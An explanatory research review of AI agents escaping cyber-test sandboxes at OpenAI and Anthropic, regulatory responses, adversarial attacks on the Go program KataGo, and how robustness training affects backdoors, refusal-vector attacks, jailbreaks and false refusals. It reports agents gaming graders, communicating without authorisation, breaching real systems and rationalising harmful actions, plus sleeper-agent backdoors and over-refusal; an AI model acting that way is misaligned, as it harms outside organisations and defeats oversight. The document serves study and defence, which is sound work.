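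The testers had assumed that each agent would work alone and that the software service would let agents install what they needed without giving them open access to the internet. Some of the tasks they set may also have been impossible. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier methods as they kept working.

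Much of the effort did not even help the agents cheat. Most of them already had the answer they needed, but they had read about the public version of ExploitGym and reasoned that the grader would also check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's internal version did not check this, so an agent that cheated could get the same mark as one that solved the task properly. As in the GPT-4o trial, the testers could not have detected the problem from the score alone.

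Training may have made the agents more likely to behave this way. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the internal model and found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication between agents both increased during the run. Some of the cheating had earned rewards, which reinforced it. The timing is consistent with those rewards contributing to the agents' later behaviour, but OpenAI says only that they may have, and it did not report a comparison with a model trained without them. The company had also reduced the models' tendency to refuse cyberattack tasks. Neither finding suggests that safety fine-tuning caused the escape. In a later test, a model's rate of compromising infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI restored the instructions and software setup of ordinary ChatGPT. That supports the company's point that the test differed greatly from its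 public products, but it does not protect the organisations that a test can reach.

### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review began on July 23, and within two days the company had identified three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to the systems of real organisations. The earliest was from April. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed the access.

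These models did not have to break out, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that provided the environment, had left it connected to the internet. Anthropic's instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. The models' task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information, and they treated real systems as part of the exercise.

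The models responded differently to signs that the systems were real. In all four runs of one scenario, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that it had reached a real company but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 noted that publishing harmful software would be unacceptable on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation and published the software, which ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but by then it had scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broken into one.

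Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The false instructions support this view for much of what the models did, but less so for Opus 4.7, which kept going after its own reasoning had contradicted them. The models still had their safety training, since Anthropic had removed only the additional filters and monitoring it uses in public products. Safety training therefore did not reliably stop this behaviour, although nothing indicates that the training caused it. Anthropic finds the newest model's decision to stop encouraging, but cautions that the three incidents were not a controlled experiment.

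Two more incidents came to light later. Anthropic found a fourth incident in a set of test sessions that its first review had missed, according to a news report carried by the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had given it internet access on purpose, so an accidental connection cannot explain those actions.

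### The regulators' response

The European Union's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, days after the first disclosures. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyber offence among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address. By mid-October the office had sent both companies requests for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises a Euronews report that the office had found the companies' voluntarily published documents insufficient.

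It is unclear whether the AI Act applies, because it exempts research activities and both companies' incidents happened during tests. Lawyers were already contesting the Act's reach in October, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. But Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report in which people familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Bloomberg also reported that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. As of December 6, the Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

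The exemption matters because the AI Act, like most pre-release testing, is based on the assumption that a model becomes dangerous to outsiders when someone deploys it. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research prototype, so a rule that applied only at release would not have covered it.

In the United States, the response has come mainly from Congress. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to OpenAI on July 31 that they were concerned about the escape and about the company's apparent failure to detect and stop the activity in real time. Lawmakers proposed one bill that would let federal authorities halt AI models and another that would require independent security audits of the most powerful ones (Office of Rep. Lieu, *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*). Neither bill had moved forward by August 11, according to The Star's *US House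 Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026), and President Trump had criticised congressional proposals to govern AI as an attempt to regulate the industry "out of business".

### What it would have taken to find them earlier

One could argue that the system worked, because quick correction is a sensible second defence against failures the tests miss. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within five days of starting to release it. Both companies stopped the cyber tests once they understood what was happening, told the organisations affected and published detailed accounts.

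This is a fair defence for GPT-4o, although it means that ordinary users did the testing. It is much weaker for the escapes. OpenAI found and corrected a problem on July 5, but its agents were back on the internet three days later because the company had closed particular routes without recognising the behaviour that led agents to look for new ones. Anthropic's incidents had gone unnoticed for up to three months, and the company found them only because another company's agents had been caught.

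Catching these failures earlier would have required different things in each case. For GPT-4o, prompts that checked whether the model agreed with bad ideas would probably have been enough, and OpenAI had already written down this concern. OpenAI could also have delayed the launch because its testers were uneasy. That would have been right in April 2025, but a company that acts on every vague impression will also delay many harmless updates, and OpenAI did not report in its account how often its testers have such doubts about models that turn out fine.

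Anthropic could have tested whether the environment could reach the internet, which would not have depended on finding one of the rare runs where a model got into a real organisation's systems. This happened in only six of its 141,006 runs, about one in 23,500, so a random sample of 10,000 runs would have had a 64% chance of including none of them. Anthropic also acknowledges that real-time monitoring and more thorough reading of the records would have helped.

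OpenAI already had monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these tests. It says that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, since OpenAI improved its monitoring after the incident, when it knew what to look for. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and the staff on call had already received an alert two weeks before the breach. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

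Outsiders have had little chance to examine why the warnings failed. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR, an independent evaluator, and Redwood Research, a safety research group. But OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at events from July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period leaves out the observation in May, the alert in June and the days before OpenAI recognised its own agents in the attack. OpenAI is itself reviewing how it handled those events.

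## Go programs trained against a known attack

OpenAI closed the routes its agents had used to reach the internet, and within days the agents had found another. Research on the board game Go has studied this problem under more controlled conditions. In 2022 researchers trained an attacker to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's developer responded with adversarial training, training the program on inputs built to make it fail. The researchers then trained new attackers to test this defence.

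### Why Go is a clean test

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19 points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones do not move, but a player can capture a connected group of enemy stones by occupying all the empty points next to it. A group that encloses two separate spaces, called eyes, is normally safe because the opponent cannot fill both at once.

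Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, chose Go because it should be an unusually easy setting for building a reliable AI system. The best programs play far above human level, so a general lack of skill cannot explain their losses. An attacker can only place a stone or pass, whereas a chatbot's users can type anything. Winning is unambiguous, so the results do not depend on an automated judge of harmfulness. Go also has no necessary trade-off like the one between complying with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, because a program that learns to beat more opponents is, in principle, a better player.

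### A weakness that years of play had missed

KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the program improves on these guesses by looking ahead. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the December 2023 version was already superhuman at 64 visits.

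David Wu published KataGo in 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals have used it since. Wang, Gleave and colleagues found its most serious weakness in 2022 and know of nobody who had exploited it before (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). They trained an attacker by having it repeatedly play a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network about any position but had no access to its weights. Because it learned only from its own moves, it could beat KataGo while still being weak at Go in general.

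In the resulting cyclic attack, the attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones around some of the attacker's stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and captures all of it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often corrects this estimate only one move before it loses the ring. A human would capture the stones inside the ring while there was still time.

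The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. More search helped KataGo, but it still lost 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move. The attacker loses to human amateurs. Wang and colleagues estimated that training the attacker took 14% as much computation as training KataGo; Tseng and colleagues later estimated 10%. A Go expert on the team learned the attack from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

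This was the team's second attack. The first made KataGo pass too early, ending the game while it was behind. Wang and colleagues blocked that attack with a fixed rule about when KataGo could pass, then trained another attacker, which found the cyclic weakness. To check whether the rule had caused this weakness, they ran the new attacker against the same network with and without the rule. The attacker won 95.7% of games with the rule and 97.3% without it, so the network already had the weakness before the rule was added.

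Wu offers an explanation in an interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. Rules of thumb for predicting a group's survival work for ordinary groups but fail for groups that form a loop. The network saw few loops in self-play, so it wrongly treats them like ordinary groups. People can also misjudge loops at first, but they usually understand them after a short explanation.

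### Three defences and the attackers that beat them

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training on hand-made positions, nine rounds of attack and defence, and a different kind of network. All three defenders beat the original cyclic attacker almost every time. The table shows how they did against attackers trained to beat them. The last column compares the computation used to train the attacker and the defender. The attacker's figure includes the training of any earlier attacker it started from.

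| Defence | New attacker | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | The same cyclic attacker | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, with bigger rings | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
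| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | The same bigger-ring attacker | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, from the ninth round | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | The same ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds | The same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Different network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

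In December 2022 Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-made positions based on the cyclic attack. He later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent as players found more examples. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the defended program, it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

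The December 2023 version had received over three times as much of this training, but it still lost to a new cyclic attacker and to the "gift" attacker, which used a different trick. Wu then added positions from both attacks. Against the May 2024 version, the gift attacker won none of its 200 games, down from a 91% win rate, and the cyclic attacker's win rate fell from 65% to 3%. So Tseng and colleagues trained another attacker, which made bigger rings and won most of its games. They built it by training an older cyclic attacker for another 293 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one day's work by one graphics processor), less than 1% of the roughly 41,500 that KataGo's own training had taken by then.

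KataGo's developer had added a small number of examples to its training data, mostly of known attacks. Tseng and colleagues tried a more thorough approach, with nine rounds of training that started from the undefended 2022 network. In each round, the defender trained by playing 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker was then trained to beat the improved defender.

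In each round, the defender was soon winning more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the attacker it was training on, although it rarely reached 100%. But the ninth attacker, which no defender had trained against, beat the final defender in 42% of games even at 65,536 visits. A separate attacker, which had never played the intermediate defenders, won 81% of games at 512 visits.

That separate attacker won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, and further training did not seem to help, so the nine rounds did provide some protection. The 5% compute share is also misleadingly low, because it counts all of KataGo's original training as part of the defence. Training the nine defenders and the nine attackers they practised against (the original one and the first eight new ones) took about 6,600 GPU-days, and training the separate attacker took 1,401, or 21% of that.

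All these attackers still used rings, though the rings differed in size, position and what was inside them. A person who knows how to stop one version can stop the others. The defender also became slightly weaker in ordinary games, losing 66% of them to the undefended 2022 network at 4,096 visits each, although it remained far stronger than any human. Go does not require a trade-off between robustness and strength, but this training method produced one.

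The Go programs known to be vulnerable probably all used convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local test for whether a group is safe, and that the test might fail on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. It played at about the level of a top professional and won two of three games against professionals.

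The transformer also lost 78% of its games to an adapted cyclic attacker. The table lists the attacker's training compute as 467% of the transformer's, but that total includes 2,223 GPU-days spent training the original cyclic attacker. Adapting it took another 409, and the transformer had received only 563, so the percentage does not mean that this attack was especially hard. The transformer became vulnerable early in training, and the vulnerability showed no sign of declining as the program became stronger. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against itself rarely meets an opponent that would exploit its blind spots.

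### The gift attack on the board

The gift attack gets KataGo to rescue an enemy group that it had almost captured. Suppose the attacker's group has only one eye and will soon die, and KataGo has a stone beside the group. KataGo places a second stone next to its first, which gains nothing, and the attacker captures both with one move.

Normally, KataGo would capture that single stone immediately. But this would return the board to its position before the gift, and the rules in these games forbid repeating an earlier position. KataGo must play elsewhere, and the attacker uses its next turn to complete a second eye. The group that was about to die is now safe, along with the territory around it.

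The project website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes one such game. By move 24, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98%, and for a long time nothing looked wrong. At move 344 it gave away two stones and revived a large group. It was apparently still ahead, but at move 366 it made the same mistake on the left side of the board and lost its lead.

A person could stop the attack by not offering the stones. KataGo's mistake is especially odd because KataGo trained under the repetition rule, and its network receives an input marking the moves the rule forbids. More search helps because the loss comes only a few moves after KataGo offers the stones. The attacker's win rate falls sharply above about 1,000 visits. The team's Go expert could reproduce the attack when KataGo used a single visit, but several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed.

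### Did the defence create the gift weakness?

KataGo's developer had trained it against ring attacks, but the next attacker, called the gift attacker, won without forming a ring. The training may have caused this new weakness, especially as adversarial training has weakened some image and language models against other attacks. Results on older networks seem to support this. In tests by Tseng and colleagues, the gift attacker won no games against the undefended 2022 network, even when KataGo used only four visits.

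However, the gift attacker had learned to beat one network, the December 2023 version. To win, it has to steer a long game into the right position, and a different opponent may not play the moves that lead there. It also won no games against the transformer at four visits. Its failure against the 2022 network could therefore mean that the network lacks the weakness, or only that this attacker cannot bring about the position that exposes it.

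Wu favours the second explanation. After the researchers told him about the attack, he found that older KataGo networks also misjudged the positions it produces. This is better evidence about the blind spot because it does not depend on whether the attacker can set up the position. But the paper does not give the age of these networks, and some may also have trained on the cyclic positions.

The December 2023 network also had a newer design than the 2022 one. The first network of that design came out in March 2023, three months after the defence began. Any difference between the old and new networks could come from the design, the defence or a year of other training.

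Tseng and colleagues did not train a gift attacker against an undefended network. They list the last KataGo network from before the defence but did not use it in their experiments. An attacker trained against that network could show whether the weakness was already there. To measure the effect of the defence, researchers would need to train two copies of the same network, one with the cyclic positions and one without, and train a new attacker against each. Until someone does this, the gift weakness is better described as one the defence failed to prevent than one it created.

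The evidence that the weaknesses were old is stronger for the cyclic attacks. The ninth attacker beat every earlier defender in its series, including at 4,096 visits. The bigger-ring attacker, trained against the May 2024 network, also worked against older ones. At 65,536 visits it won 35% of games against the December 2023 network, while the cyclic attacker trained specifically against that network won 27%. Training had protected KataGo against only some rings.

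### Cheap to fix, expensive to find

Tseng and colleagues did find that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute. Over the nine rounds, training the defenders took 282 GPU-days, while training the attackers took 5,114, about 18 times as much. They suggest that a Go program might become fully robust if it could train on enough different attacks, and that the way to achieve this is to reduce the compute needed to find new ones. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or using defences that keep learning during an attack.

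Wu is less optimistic about collecting examples. In the same interview, which Go Magic adapted from the podcast All Things Go, he said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, but that as a research problem "the issue is still unsolved". Rings can differ in size, in the number of empty points around them, in the kinds of eyes they have and in how they interact with neighbouring groups, and the training data is always likely to miss some combination of these features. The nine rounds fit this view, since each defender handled the rings it had seen and the next attacker found another. But the experiment was too short to show what would happen after a thousand rounds.

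*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) later tested a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers and was trained on human games. The original cyclic attacker succeeded in 23.9% of 720 games that started with a ring already on the board, compared with 70.4% against a purely convolutional network trained on the same human games. This suggests that network design matters more than the earlier transformer experiment implied. But the paper used only the old attacker, which every defence in the table could also beat, and did not train a new one against its network.

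KataGo adopted a transformer-based design in 2026. The analysis service AI Sensei reports in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that the new design plays better at about the same speed and misreads complicated fights less often. These gains are in ordinary play, where KataGo was already superhuman when it lost to the cyclic attack. Finding out whether the new design is harder to exploit requires testing it against an attacker trained to beat it.

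## Robustness training that weakened models against other attacks

The Go experiments did not settle whether training against one attack creates the next weakness or only fails to prevent it. Researchers have since tested image and language models before and after such training, using attacks that the training left out. In some tests, the model was more vulnerable to these attacks after training, or a planted backdoor became stronger. More recent language models have mostly become harder to attack, but they also refuse more harmless requests.

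### Training on the worst case

In its standard form, adversarial training changes each example so that the model does as badly as possible on it, and then trains on the changed version. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, write the objective as

$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_p\le\epsilon}\;\mathcal{L}\big(g_{\theta_2}(f_{\theta_1}(x_i+\delta_i)),\,y_i\big)$$

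Here $x_i$ is an input, such as an image, and $y_i$ is the correct output. The first part of the model, $f$, turns the input into internal activations, and the second part, $g$, turns those into an output. Their weights are $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, together $\theta$. The change to the input is $\delta_i$, and $\|\delta_i\|_p$ is its size. With $p=2$ this is ordinary distance, and with $p=\infty$ it is the largest change to any one pixel. The radius $\epsilon$ caps the size, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is high when the output is wrong. The inner maximum finds the change within the radius that raises the loss most, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights to lower that loss.

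Nobody can change a word by a tiny amount, so for language models researchers often change the embeddings instead, the lists of numbers that stand for tokens inside the model. Latent adversarial training goes deeper and changes the activations:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_p\le\epsilon}\;\mathcal{L}\big(g_{\theta_2}(f_{\theta_1}(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The only difference is where $\delta_i$ enters. A developer who doesn't know which inputs cause a failure cannot train on them, but perturbing the activations may trigger the same failure without those inputs. But some activations could never arise from a real input, so part of the training may guard against failures that cannot happen.

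Both objectives cover only changes within the radius. They provide no guarantee about other kinds of attack, so researchers have to measure the effect on those attacks experimentally.

### An image model that lost robustness

Casper and colleagues planted eight backdoors in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. Each backdoor made the model give a particular wrong label when a picture contained its trigger. Four triggers were small patches pasted onto the picture, and four were features that some pictures already contained. The researchers then fine-tuned the model for one pass through clean images, using adversarial training, latent adversarial training or random changes to the activations. They repeated this with different limits on the size of the perturbations, saved checkpoints during each run, and tested them against 18 types of attack that they had not used in training.

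In most of the adversarial training runs, most checkpoints were less robust to the 18 attacks than the model had been before training, so the training had introduced this weakness. Latent training did much better, producing every checkpoint with the best available combination of accuracy on clean and attacked images. It also removed the patch backdoors more effectively, but the two methods performed almost equally on backdoors tied to natural features.

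The 18 attacks came from an earlier project that had found a benefit from adversarial training. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) described an early version of the project in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. They trained image classifiers against changes of up to $\epsilon$ per pixel and tested them on six other attacks, including simulated fog and snow. A score of 100 means the classifier did as well as one trained against the attack being tested.

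| Training radius | Accuracy on clean images | Score on the trained attack | Mean score on six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Casper and colleagues see no conflict between the two results, since some of their runs and checkpoints also became more robust. The table partly supports that view. As the training radius rose above 8, the classifier became more robust to the attack it trained against, at least up to 16, and less robust to the others, which suggests that it had specialised. But even at a radius of 32, it scored more than twice as high on unforeseen attacks as a classifier with no adversarial training. Too large a radius therefore cannot fully explain why most of the ResNet checkpoints ended up below their starting point. The ResNet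 had also started as a fully trained, poisoned network and received only one pass of fine-tuning, and no experiment has separated the effects of these differences. The safest conclusion is that adversarial training can reduce robustness to new attacks in some set-ups, and that a developer has to measure whether it did.

### Ignoring changes that matter

Robustness training can create a weakness by making a model ignore too much. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) distinguish two opposite errors. Let $F(x)$ be the label a model gives to an image $x$, and $h(x)$ the label people give it. Suppose someone changes $x$ into $x^*$, with $\|x^*-x\|\le\epsilon$.

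| Error | Model's label | People's label |
|---|---|---|
| Too sensitive | changes: $F(x^*)\ne F(x)$ | stays: $h(x^*)=h(x)$ |
| Too invariant | stays: $F(x^*)=F(x)$ | changes: $h(x^*)\ne h(x)$ |

Adversarial training targets only the errors in the first row. It teaches the model to keep its answer under any change within the radius, on the assumption that no such change alters the true label.

In one of the paper's examples, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5. Suppose that adding 30 stray pixels to the margin would leave it looking like a 3. If the training radius is 10 pixels, the model never learns to ignore the stray pixels and may misread the image that contains them. If the radius is 30, the model learns to ignore them, but it also learns to answer "3" for the image that people now read as a 5. No radius gets both images right, because any radius of 20 or more includes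 the change that turns the 3 into a 5, and any radius below 30 excludes the stray pixels.

A better measure of how much an image has changed would solve this, if changing the digit always counted as a larger change than adding any amount of harmless clutter. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as recognising the digits perfectly, because anyone who had it could label a new image by finding the nearest labelled one.

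They tested the trade-off on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A program altered 100 images within a fixed limit to try to turn each into another digit, and 40 people labelled the results. When the program could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, people saw a new digit in 21 images. An undefended model gave the same label as people on 33% of these, and a model adversarially trained against changes of that size did so on none. The sample is small, but the pattern held when the program could change a few pixels by any amount. People then saw a new digit in 55 images, and the undefended model gave the same label on 80% of them, compared with 38% for a model built to resist such changes. All these models scored 99% on unaltered digits, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have shown the difference.

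The trade-off also undermined a mathematical guarantee. Another model was proven to classify at least 87% of test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. One of the researchers altered 50 digits by hand within that limit, and the model's labels matched people's on 12% of them. The proof was valid, but it was based on the original labels, and people gave 88% of the altered images a different label.

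Such a model can pass its tests because the standard data contain tidy, centred digits and almost no shapes that fall between two digits. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data reduced the problem, but models trained to resist large changes still did worse than the undefended model.

This trade-off cannot be the main explanation for the ResNet result, because an attack such as fog is meant to leave the true label unchanged. A likelier cause is that the model specialised in one kind of change, as in the lower rows of Kang and colleagues' table. The trade-off may be more relevant to false refusals in language models. A harmless request can differ from a harmful one by a single word, and a model that has learned to ignore small differences may refuse both.

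### Planted backdoors that grew stronger

Backdoors are a hard case for robustness training because the developer does not know what triggers them. Casper and colleagues planted eight in Llama-2-7B-chat, each linking a keyword to a string of nonsense. They then fine-tuned the model on 10,000 good answers that did not contain the keywords, again with perturbations. With one set of conversations, latent training removed the backdoors more effectively than changes to the embeddings did, but with another set it was less effective.

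At some settings and stopping points, the training raised the probability that the nonsense would follow the keyword. This happened with both kinds of adversarial training and with random perturbations, so the effect does not require a search for the worst case, and further fine-tuning of almost any sort might be enough to cause it. The researchers measured probabilities, and a higher probability does not always mean that the model would write the nonsense more often.

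Casper and colleagues compare this with *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), an experiment that made the problem widely known. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave normally until they saw a particular cue, and then to act harmfully. The behaviour persisted through supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and adversarial training. Sometimes adversarial training taught the models to recognise the cue more precisely and so hide the behaviour better.

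Suppose a backdoored model misbehaves when its input contains a particular cue, and occasionally when it contains something similar. Testers who don't know the cue find some of the similar inputs, and training penalises the misbehaviour on them. The model can reduce its loss either by giving up the behaviour altogether or by learning to distinguish the cue from similar inputs. If it learns to distinguish them, the testers' attacks stop working but the backdoor remains. The harmful behaviour was there before this training, but the training has removed the evidence that would have led someone to it.

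Hubinger and colleagues built the backdoor deliberately, by training the models to misbehave only on one cue. A flaw that develops by accident may be less neatly organised and easier to train away. The experiment shows that adversarial training can fail in this way if a model has such a backdoor, but not how often models acquire one. This limitation would matter more if only an attacker could produce a cue, but alignment training can also leave cues behind by accident.

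Later work on planted flaws gives another reason not to generalise from a single flaw. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tested seven methods that train a model to agree with itself, on 108 models with planted flaws. Two resemble adversarial training because they teach a model to treat a prompt with a misleading addition as it would treat the prompt alone. These two cut reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, by 55 and 49 percentage points. However, they also raised sycophancy by 19 and 10 points on average, although the smaller rise was not consistent from run to run.

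Africa and Mani trace the difference to how stable each flaw was. The reward-hacking models cheated in many different ways, and consistency training disrupted this. The sycophantic models agreed with users so regularly that their own answers, which served as the training targets, already contained the flaw. On average across the methods, training made the base versions of Llama 3.1 about 20 points more sycophantic but did not change sycophancy in the instruction-tuned versions, so finished assistants may be less at risk. Harmful compliance rose in 489 of 494 runs, from almost zero to an average score of 0.11 out of 1. But Cao and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning can also increase harmful compliance, so the rise may have little to do with consistency. Africa and Mani leave open whether planted flaws are good stand-ins for natural ones.

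### An attack built from the hardened model

A defence can also change what an attacker can learn from a model. In many chat models, the difference between refusing and complying lies largely along one direction in the internal activations. Someone with access to the weights can estimate this direction, called a refusal vector, and remove it while the model runs. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) tested whether latent adversarial training protects against this attack in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*. They compared the standard Llama-2-7B-chat with one version trained with perturbed embeddings and another trained with perturbed activations, and attacked each model using its own refusal vector.

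On 520 harmful requests, the version with embedding training still refused 38.1%, the standard model 20.4% and the version with latent training 16.9%. Abbas and colleagues conclude that latent training made the model more vulnerable to attacks built from itself. The latent-trained version did refuse far less often than the embedding-trained one, but it was only 3.5 points below the standard model. The 95% intervals for those two, 13.7% to 20.1% for latent training and 16.9% to 23.9% for the standard model, overlap, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

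The vector from the latent-trained model was also the most effective against all three models. After latent training, two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in the difference between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 54% in the standard model, so a single vector could capture more of that difference. When Abbas and colleagues attacked all three models with the same vector, the latent-trained model resisted slightly better, though they call this improvement marginal. The training may therefore have let attackers build a more effective vector without making the model itself easier to break.

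This still matters for a developer who releases the weights, because an attacker can take the vector from the hardened model and use it on other models. It matters much less for a model that people can reach only through a company's website. The study covers one small model from 2023 and one kind of attack.

### Newer language models

Recent experiments are more encouraging. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, compared several methods on Llama-3-8B. The strongest attack used a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text at any position, to write natural-sounding prompts to fit a given harmful answer. The researchers also trained on prompts generated this way, with and without worst-case changes to the embeddings. The first four columns of figures give attack success rates.

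| Training | Random changes to the text | Optimised suffix | Diffusion-written prompts | Any of five attacks | Harmless borderline requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99% | 39% | 98% | 100% | 66% |
| Changes to embeddings | 0% | 4% | 88% | 88% | 46% |
| Changes to activations | 0% | 9% | 94% | 94% | 44% |
| Generated prompts only | 88% | 20% | 23% | 88% | 54% |
| Generated prompts and changes to embeddings | 0% | 8% | 32% | 36% | 46% |

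None of the training methods made the model weaker against any of these attacks. The two standard methods nearly eliminated some attacks but left the diffusion-written prompts almost as effective as before. A developer who had tested only the first two attacks would have seen success rates below 10% on a model that the third attack could break nine times in ten.

The training in the last row included the kind of prompt that the model then resisted. The result shows that wider training data protect against more attacks, but it is little evidence about attacks outside the wider set. Similarly, in the row above, training on generated prompts alone left the random changes working 88% of the time. In Qwen2.5-14B, the combined method cut the success rate for any of the attacks from 100% to 18%, but the share of harmless requests that the model answered also fell, from 75% to 46%.

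The best evidence that such training can help broadly comes from Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on plain harmful requests with changes to the activations, then tested them on seven jailbreaks not included in the training. An existing form of latent training reduced the harmfulness score for all seven attacks on all three models, but the gains were uneven. On Qwen2.5-7B, the score for an optimised suffix fell from 49.9 to 6.9 out of 100, while the score for an attack that disguises requests as code fell only from 23.3 to 19.9.

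Chen and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of perturbations, which had all pushed the model towards similar harmful answers. Their method searches for many directions at once and favours those that shift the model's deeper activations strongly and in different ways. This lowered the score for the code attack to 6.3. Using only the 64 most dissimilar directions worked as well as using all 512, so variety seems to matter more than quantity. Training on the same refusals without perturbations left the model much more vulnerable, which is good evidence that the perturbations helped.

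All the trained models also refused more harmless requests. On Llama-3-8B, the false refusal rate rose from 10% to 38% with the existing method and to 20% with the new one. *CHASE* (2026) reports a similar tradeoff. Training on attacks that another model had discovered by reinforcement learning protected against a wider range of attacks than training on fixed templates. But the trained model refused too many harmless requests involving fiction or role-play, the framings that attackers use most.

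Recent work still finds that robustness training can weaken models against other attacks. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) examines models that rank or score text. Training on paraphrases made some models that reorder search results less robust to simple wording manipulations, and the usual forms of adversarial training did not reliably help against inserted content. However, training often improved both robustness and ordinary performance.

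Gemma models can produce increasingly distressed replies when a user keeps rejecting their answers. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-27B to reply as calmly as it would without the rejections. Its average frustration score fell from 4.5 to 0.5 out of 10, but the success rate of harmful requests rose from 49% to 87%, the largest recent loss of robustness from this kind of training. Gautam and colleagues think the model learned to stay calm and keep engaging even when it should refuse.

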